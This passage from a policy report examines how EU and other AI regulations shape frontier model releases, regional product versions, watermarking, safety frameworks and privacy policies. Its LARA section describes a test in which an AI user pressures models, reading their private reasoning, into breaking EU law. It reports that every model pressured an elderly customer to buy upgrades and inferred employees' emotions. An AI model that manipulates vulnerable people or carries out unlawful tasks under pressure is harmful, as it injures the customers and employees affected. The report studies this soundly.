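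Apple Intelligence, an earlier set of AI features, fits this pattern less well. In June 2024 Apple said it would withhold the features from European iPhones because of uncertainty about the DMA. By October it had announced that they would start to arrive in April 2025. Apple set that date before the Commission published its detailed decisions on access to the iPhone in March 2025, so it had either found a lawful way to launch in the meantime or overstated the problem at the start.

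Comparing countries may not show why a company withheld a product. A company that launches in the UK but not in the EU may fear stricter EU regulators, or may see the EU as a more valuable target for political pressure. Switzerland could be a better test of whether privacy law is the reason, because its privacy rules resemble the GDPR but it isn't subject to the DMA. But companies may exclude Switzerland only because they group it with the rest of Europe.

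How much a company loses by waiting also matters. A developer that gives up a large part of its revenue for a year probably has a serious legal or technical problem. Meta gave up little by withholding free models. Google charges European subscribers the same prices as Americans even though the European plans lack Spark, so it loses little unless Europeans cancel.

Repeating GovAI's count for releases after August 2026 would provide the most useful evidence of the AI Act's effect. If the new fines make developers more cautious, delays should increase for systemic-risk models in the EU but not in the UK, and should affect text models as well as those that handle images and sound. Delays mainly to models trained on personal data would still suggest that the GDPR is the cause.

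## How does early compliance change the product?

So far, compliance has visibly changed the notices, settings, labels and published safety documents that accompany AI models. There is much less evidence that it has changed how the models behave. A developer that serves Europe can build one version to the strictest rules it faces and sell it everywhere, or keep separate regional versions. Most do some of each, depending on which part of the product a rule affects.

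### One version or several

The legal scholar Anu Bradford coined the term "Brussels effect" in 2012. She argued that companies choose to apply EU rules outside the EU when five conditions hold. The EU market must be too large to give up, its regulators must be able to enforce the rules, and the rules must be stricter than those elsewhere. Customers must be unable to escape the rules by buying from another country. Making separate versions for different markets must be impractical or too expensive.

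*The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (Siegmann and Anderljung, 2022) applied these conditions to the draft AI Act. It predicted that companies would sell some EU-compliant AI products in other countries too. Its most confident prediction was for medical devices, because manufacturers usually sell one device worldwide and would have to repeat expensive safety studies for a second version. It predicted little effect on credit scoring and government uses of AI, whose markets are already regional. It suggested that companies might also sell EU-compliant general-purpose models elsewhere, but the draft did not yet have rules for them.

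Much depends on the last condition. Once Halden has built a version for the EU, selling it elsewhere costs some amount *v* per user, including sales lost if the product is worse. Keeping a second version costs a fixed amount *D*. If Halden has *n* users outside the EU, one version is cheaper when

*n* × *v* < *D*.

Suppose Halden has 50 million users outside the EU. An EU rule on training data makes its model slightly worse, which costs Halden €0.20 per user, or €10 million. Training a second model without the restriction would cost €80 million, so Halden sells the restricted model everywhere. A rule requiring a consent screen also costs €0.20 per user, because some people quit during sign-up. But Halden can switch the screen off outside the EU for €500,000, so it does.

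Siegmann and Anderljung call splitting a product into regional versions near the start of development "early forking". A later split can take little work. For example, after a 2018 revision of the rules on driver assistance, Tesla reduced Autopilot's functions in Europe with a software update and left its cars elsewhere unchanged.

Companies sometimes offer one version of a product everywhere even when separate versions would cost little. Google and Facebook, for example, applied an EU code on online hate speech worldwide. Siegmann and Anderljung suggest that offering one version is easier in an industry with a few large companies, because if all of them adopt the same standard, none loses customers to a laxer competitor. A company with lower standards abroad also risks bad publicity, as Nestlé found when consumer groups criticised its products in developing countries.

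### Which requirements can stay in one region

The table sorts requirements by where they affect the product. It extends Siegmann and Anderljung's reasoning to the rules on general-purpose models, which came later.

| Requirement | What it affects | Can a developer confine it to one region? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Respecting copyright opt-outs | Training data | Only by training a second model |
| Safety testing | The finished model | Hardly, if every region gets the same model |
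| Protecting the model from theft | Data centres and staff access | No, because a thief needs only one copy |
| Trained refusals | Fine-tuning, the training that follows the main run | Yes, at some cost |
| Blocking certain requests or answers | Filters around the model | Yes |
| Notices, consent and age checks | The app or website | Yes, cheaply |

If Halden's crawler skips a French newspaper that has opted out, the newspaper's articles are also missing from the model that Koreans use. If Halden tests whether the model will help with cyberattacks and fixes a weakness, users everywhere benefit. But a Korean user may never see a European privacy notice.

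Some data rules encourage companies to make regional versions instead of one product. China, India and Indonesia have laws that require companies to store or process certain data inside the country. A company that already runs separate systems for this reason saves less by keeping one product. The draft AI Act also required developers of high-risk systems to consider where people would use them. Siegmann and Anderljung warned that a strict reading, under which a system for Europe needed European training data, would force companies to make regional versions.

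### ChatGPT in Italy

OpenAI's response to Italy's March 2023 ban on ChatGPT shows how a developer divides its product changes between regions. OpenAI complied late, since ChatGPT had already been on the market for four months. Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, had objected to the lack of information given to people whose data OpenAI collected and to the legal basis for training on that data.

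The authority listed its conditions for lifting the ban in the Garante's *ChatGPT* (2023). By 30 April, OpenAI had to:

- publish a notice explaining how it processed data, and show it to Italians before they signed up;
- stop relying on its contract with users as the legal basis for training, and rely on consent or legitimate interest instead;
- let people, including those who had never used ChatGPT, correct or erase false information about themselves and object to the use of their data;
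- ask Italian users their age.

OpenAI could wait until 30 September to introduce an age-verification system. The Garante's order, *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023*, required at least one of the tools to be available "at least" to people connecting from Italy, so OpenAI could decide how much further to extend it.

OpenAI made different choices for different changes. The table combines its announcement with the list of changes in *At the speed of AI* (2023), by the law firm Lewis Silkin, and with Privacy Laws & Business' *Italy’s Garante imposes and then withdraws a ban on ChatGPT*.

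| Change | Who got it |
| --- | --- |
| Setting to turn off chat history and training | All users |
| Tool for exporting one's data | All users |
| Page explaining the use of personal data in training | Anyone who visited the website |
| Form for objecting to training | People in Europe |
| Age question and "welcome back" screen | Users in Italy |

ANSA's *More transparency, user rights from ChatGPT* (2023) reports that the Garante described the extra information as available to Europeans and "in some cases, also non-European users". Lewis Silkin lists the training setting as a feature for Europeans, but OpenAI's *New ways to manage your data in ChatGPT* announced it for everyone a few days before ChatGPT returned to Italy.

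That announcement doesn't mention Italy, so the link is inferred from the timing. BGR's *ChatGPT Got A Big Privacy Upgrade* attributes OpenAI's first privacy controls to pressure from regulators. OpenAI also had a commercial reason to add them, since it used the same post to announce a subscription for businesses that wanted more control over their data.

In the first version of the setting, anyone who refused to let OpenAI train on their chats also lost their chat history. OpenAI later let people refuse training and keep their history, but BGR's writer had trouble finding that option until an update in April 2024. A company that plans for a right to object before launch can store the choices about training and history separately from the start.

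OpenAI changed its website within weeks, but problems in the model were harder to fix, and the published lists of changes include no retraining. Lewis Silkin noted that it was unclear whether OpenAI had lawfully collected the data it had already used, or whether a deletion request would extend to that data. OpenAI warned that it might be unable to correct false information, and told people to ask for deletion instead.

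Verifying people's ages also proved harder than asking for them, and the Garante (2024) still listed the lack of age verification among its reasons for the later fine.

### Marking AI-generated content

Article 50 of the AI Act, which has applied since August 2026, requires providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video to mark the output so that software can recognise it as AI-generated. Users of these systems must visibly label deepfakes, a separate duty that had no grace period.

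OpenAI signed the EU's 2026 code on marking AI content. It uses two methods together, as Gao reports:

- C2PA, an industry standard, attaches signed information to a file about how someone made it. The information can be detailed, but a screenshot or an upload to some websites removes it.
- SynthID, a watermark that Google DeepMind developed, changes the image or sound itself in ways people don't notice. It survives many edits but carries less information.

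OpenAI has extended the methods to audio and says it will cover text and other formats as standards mature. Text is difficult to watermark because a mark hidden in the choice of words can disappear when someone paraphrases or translates the text. A watermark can also drive customers away. The Wall Street Journal reported in August 2024 that OpenAI had built a text watermark but not released it, partly because nearly 30 percent of ChatGPT users in a survey said they would use the product less if it had a watermark and a competitor's didn't.

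Gao doesn't report which countries OpenAI uses the marks in. OpenAI began adding C2PA information to images for users generally, not only Europeans, in February 2024, more than two years before Article 50 applied. The EU duty therefore can't be the only reason for the worldwide marks, though OpenAI knew by then that the duty was coming.

Developers have practical reasons to mark everything. A developer that marks only Europeans' images has to work out who is European, and a picture made in Toronto can be on a German website within minutes. China has required labels on AI-generated content since September 2025, and a California law on marking images, video and audio was due to apply from the same day as Article 50. As more large markets require a mark, a developer gains less by leaving it out elsewhere. A visible label is easier to confine to one region because the developer can add it in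 the app.

### One safety framework for three sets of rules

A developer can use much of the same safety work to meet the EU's Code of Practice, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. CSIS finds that all three share four duties: writing a safety framework, publishing it (with secrets removed if necessary), assessing what dangerous things the model can do, and reducing the risks. All three also call for security measures to protect the model.

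The differences are mostly in scope and timing.

| | EU Code of Practice | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Framework, risk assessment and mitigation | Required | Required | Required |
| Evaluation by outsiders | Required, with exceptions | Developer discloses whether it used any | Developer discloses whether it used any |
| Large-scale manipulation and risks to fundamental rights | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |
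| Usual deadline for reporting an incident | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Deadline if death or serious injury is imminent | No separate deadline | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Included | Included | Not included |

Suppose Halden's model causes a serious cybersecurity breach that New York, the EU and California all count as an incident. Halden has 72 hours to tell New York, five days to tell the EU's AI Office and 15 days to tell California. It would probably set up one internal procedure that meets New York's deadline. But following New York's rules everywhere wouldn't be enough, because the EU also expects reports on harms that the American laws leave out, such as violations of fundamental rights.

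The Code lets a provider skip outside evaluation if its model is similar to one already considered safe, or if the provider can't find qualified experts. If Halden arranges an evaluation for Europe, it can disclose the same evaluation in California and New York. That evaluation would also help Halden comply with Illinois's bill.

CSIS argues that the rules evolved together, although this overlap looks like a Brussels effect. President Biden's 2023 executive order set an early computing threshold that American bills copied and that EU negotiators used as a benchmark. The same people also worked on several of the texts. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio supported a California bill and then chaired a group that drafted part of the EU Code. Rishi Bommasani of Stanford was a vice-chair for the Code and co-wrote a report that informed California's law.

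The companies also shaped the rules. A 2025 Oxford study that CSIS cites found that developers' own safety frameworks already matched much of the Code, so the Code's drafters partly wrote down what the companies were already doing.

### Separate versions for China

There is little public evidence about versions of frontier models made for China, partly because OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their services there. Siegmann and Anderljung don't expect Chinese rules to change what companies sell elsewhere, because companies often already make separate products for the Chinese market, but they discuss this only briefly.

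Apple chose a local supplier to offer a separate product in China. In February 2025 Alibaba's chairman, Joe Tsai, said that Apple would use his company's AI for iPhones there. Apple uses other models elsewhere. Splitting the product this early is expensive, but a model trained to satisfy Chinese censors would be hard to sell in America.

Siegmann and Anderljung thought that Chinese rules might instead spread through Chinese companies' exports, and DeepSeek's R1 model is an example. WIRED reported in January 2025 that DeepSeek censored political topics in two ways. Its own app used a filter, which people could avoid by running the model elsewhere. But training had also given the model a bias that remained in downloaded copies, so anyone who downloaded R1 outside China got a product shaped partly by Chinese law. In February 2025, the American company Perplexity published a version of R1 that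 it had retrained to remove the censorship.

### What privacy policies show

The most systematic comparison of regional differences examines companies' privacy policies rather than their models' behavior. Tao, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models*, collected 74 versions of privacy policies and 115 related documents from 11 developers in five countries, up to August 2025. They used archived web pages to compare each version with the one before it. Software matched similar sentences and found 3,463 additions, deletions and changes, which two researchers sorted by subject.

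Developers have adapted their policies and terms to local law. OpenAI has a separate privacy policy for Europe, Anthropic adds a section for Brazil to its main policy, and Meta publishes separate AI terms for the UK. Some differences apply to individual US states. Meta tells users not to upload images of people from Illinois or Texas unless they have the legal authority to consent on those people's behalf, apparently because both states have strict biometric data laws.

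Other changes made the text less specific. OpenAI renamed a section on "California privacy rights" to cover additional American states, and replaced references to California's privacy law with "local law". Mistral grouped the GDPR and the California law under "Applicable Data Protection Law". This lets a developer keep one text as new laws appear, but makes it harder for readers to find out which rights they have. The policies averaged 3,346 words, about 50% longer than ordinary software policies in 2019.

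European terms have spread beyond Europe. DeepSeek, for instance, identifies a "data controller", the GDPR's term for whoever decides why and how to use personal data. Companies may have spread some of these terms by copying one another. Tao and colleagues found clauses in xAI's and Alibaba's policies that closely resemble an earlier one from Anthropic.

Companies changed their policies after regulators acted against them specifically. OpenAI added explanations of its legal basis about a month after the Italian ban, and xAI added a section for Europe nearly three months after Ireland's regulator took X to court over training on European users' data. Biden's executive order had no visible effect. Tao and colleagues treat these timings as correlations. Product launches prompted many of the other changes.

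Only Mistral mentioned the AI Act in its privacy policy. This is weak evidence for Tao and colleagues' view that the Act has had little influence. The Act's duties on general-purpose models began in the month their data ended, and they concern technical documents and training summaries, which developers don't normally put in a privacy policy.

### Does compliance on paper change what a model does?

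In 2026, the Aithos Foundation tested 12 leading models and found that they often help a business break EU law when the task they are given requires breaking it. Aithos' *No frontier model has acceptable levels of compliance* describes more than 3,000 runs of the test, called LARA. The models' average scores ranged from 7 to 54 percent compliant.

Each of LARA's ten scenarios concerns one legal provision, six from the AI Act and four from the GDPR. A run works as follows:

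1. The model receives a job, instructions and simulated tools such as email and customer records. It can't complete the job as instructed without breaking the provision.
2. A second AI plays the user and supplies the results of the tools. It tries to overcome any reluctance.
3. Three AI judges read the conversation and the text of the law, and decide whether the model complied.
4. Human experts, including lawyers, review the verdicts and correct them where necessary.

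In one scenario, an elderly customer worries about a low-battery warning, and the model is told to sell upgrades to everyone. Every model expressed concern and then pressed her to buy. In another, a team leader asks how engaged the staff are, judging by their messages. Every model inferred the employees' emotions in every run, although the AI Act bans this at work.

Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest score, 54 percent. Mistral, the only European developer in the test, scored 12 percent. (A later ranking, from 8 June 2026, had 13 models and a top score of 63 percent for Claude Opus 4.8, according to MolTrust (2026), a company blog.)

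These scores don't estimate how often models break the law in ordinary use. Aithos chose tasks that required a violation, didn't tell the models to obey the law, and let the AI that played the user read the model's private reasoning to find better ways to pressure it. The ten scenarios also test only a small part of two long laws. The judges were three of the leading models, including Claude Opus 4.7 itself, although they agreed with the human reviewers 96.7 percent of the time.

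A low score also doesn't mean the developer broke the law. Aithos says liability falls on the organisation that provides or deploys the agent, not on the company that supplies the model. The duties on general-purpose models don't require a model to refuse a manager's request for a report on staff morale. Mistral could therefore follow the Code of Practice fully and still score 12 percent.

LARA shows that a business can't rely on the model to stop it from breaking the law. A bank that buys a model with perfect documentation still needs its own checks. Nobody has yet published a test that isolates the effect of compliance, such as a comparison of the same model before and after its developer adopted the Code, or of the European and American versions of one product.

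Inferring employees' emotions at work is illegal in the EU but legal in much of the United States, so training a model to refuse to do it would remove a lawful feature for American customers. A regional instruction or filter would avoid this, but only if the system has the employees' locations. Aithos also warns that methods for keeping models within the law could restrict users' legitimate freedoms.

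### Gains and costs of designing early

Designing for a rule before training helps most when the rule affects the model itself. It helps much less when the rule requires only a notice or a question about the user's age, which OpenAI could add in weeks.

Business customers may also reward early compliance. Siegmann and Anderljung compare AI to goods whose quality buyers can't judge even after using them. An employer may never find out whether a hiring tool discriminates, so evidence of compliance can make it more willing to buy. In Australia and New Zealand, buyers already treat the EU's CE safety mark as a sign of quality. A company that builds a hiring tool on Halden's model might pay more if the model comes with the documents the company needs. These are reasonable predictions, but Siegmann and Anderljung made them before the Act existed, and public sales figures to confirm them for frontier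 models are lacking.

A developer can avoid the work of complying by forbidding a regulated use. In 2022, OpenAI's rules for GPT-3 didn't allow customers to use it to help decide who got credit, a job or housing, all of which the draft EU AI Act classed as high-risk. Forbidding a use takes the developer little effort, but customers lose something they might have wanted.

Compliance can also make a product slower or less capable. Human oversight takes time, and Siegmann and Anderljung mention a possible trade-off between a system's accuracy and how well people can understand it. Nobody has measured these losses for current frontier models. Features that companies withhold only from Europe are easier to count than features they drop everywhere because of a European rule, since a feature that never launches leaves no public record.

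Rules can change after a developer has built them into its product, as the EU's high-risk rules did in 2026. If Halden has put a rule into a regional setting, it can change the setting in a day. If it instead removed data or trained the model to refuse, users in every country may be affected until Halden retrains the model or releases the next one. Halden therefore has good reason to respect copyright opt-outs early, and to put rules that legislators are still debating into settings and filters.
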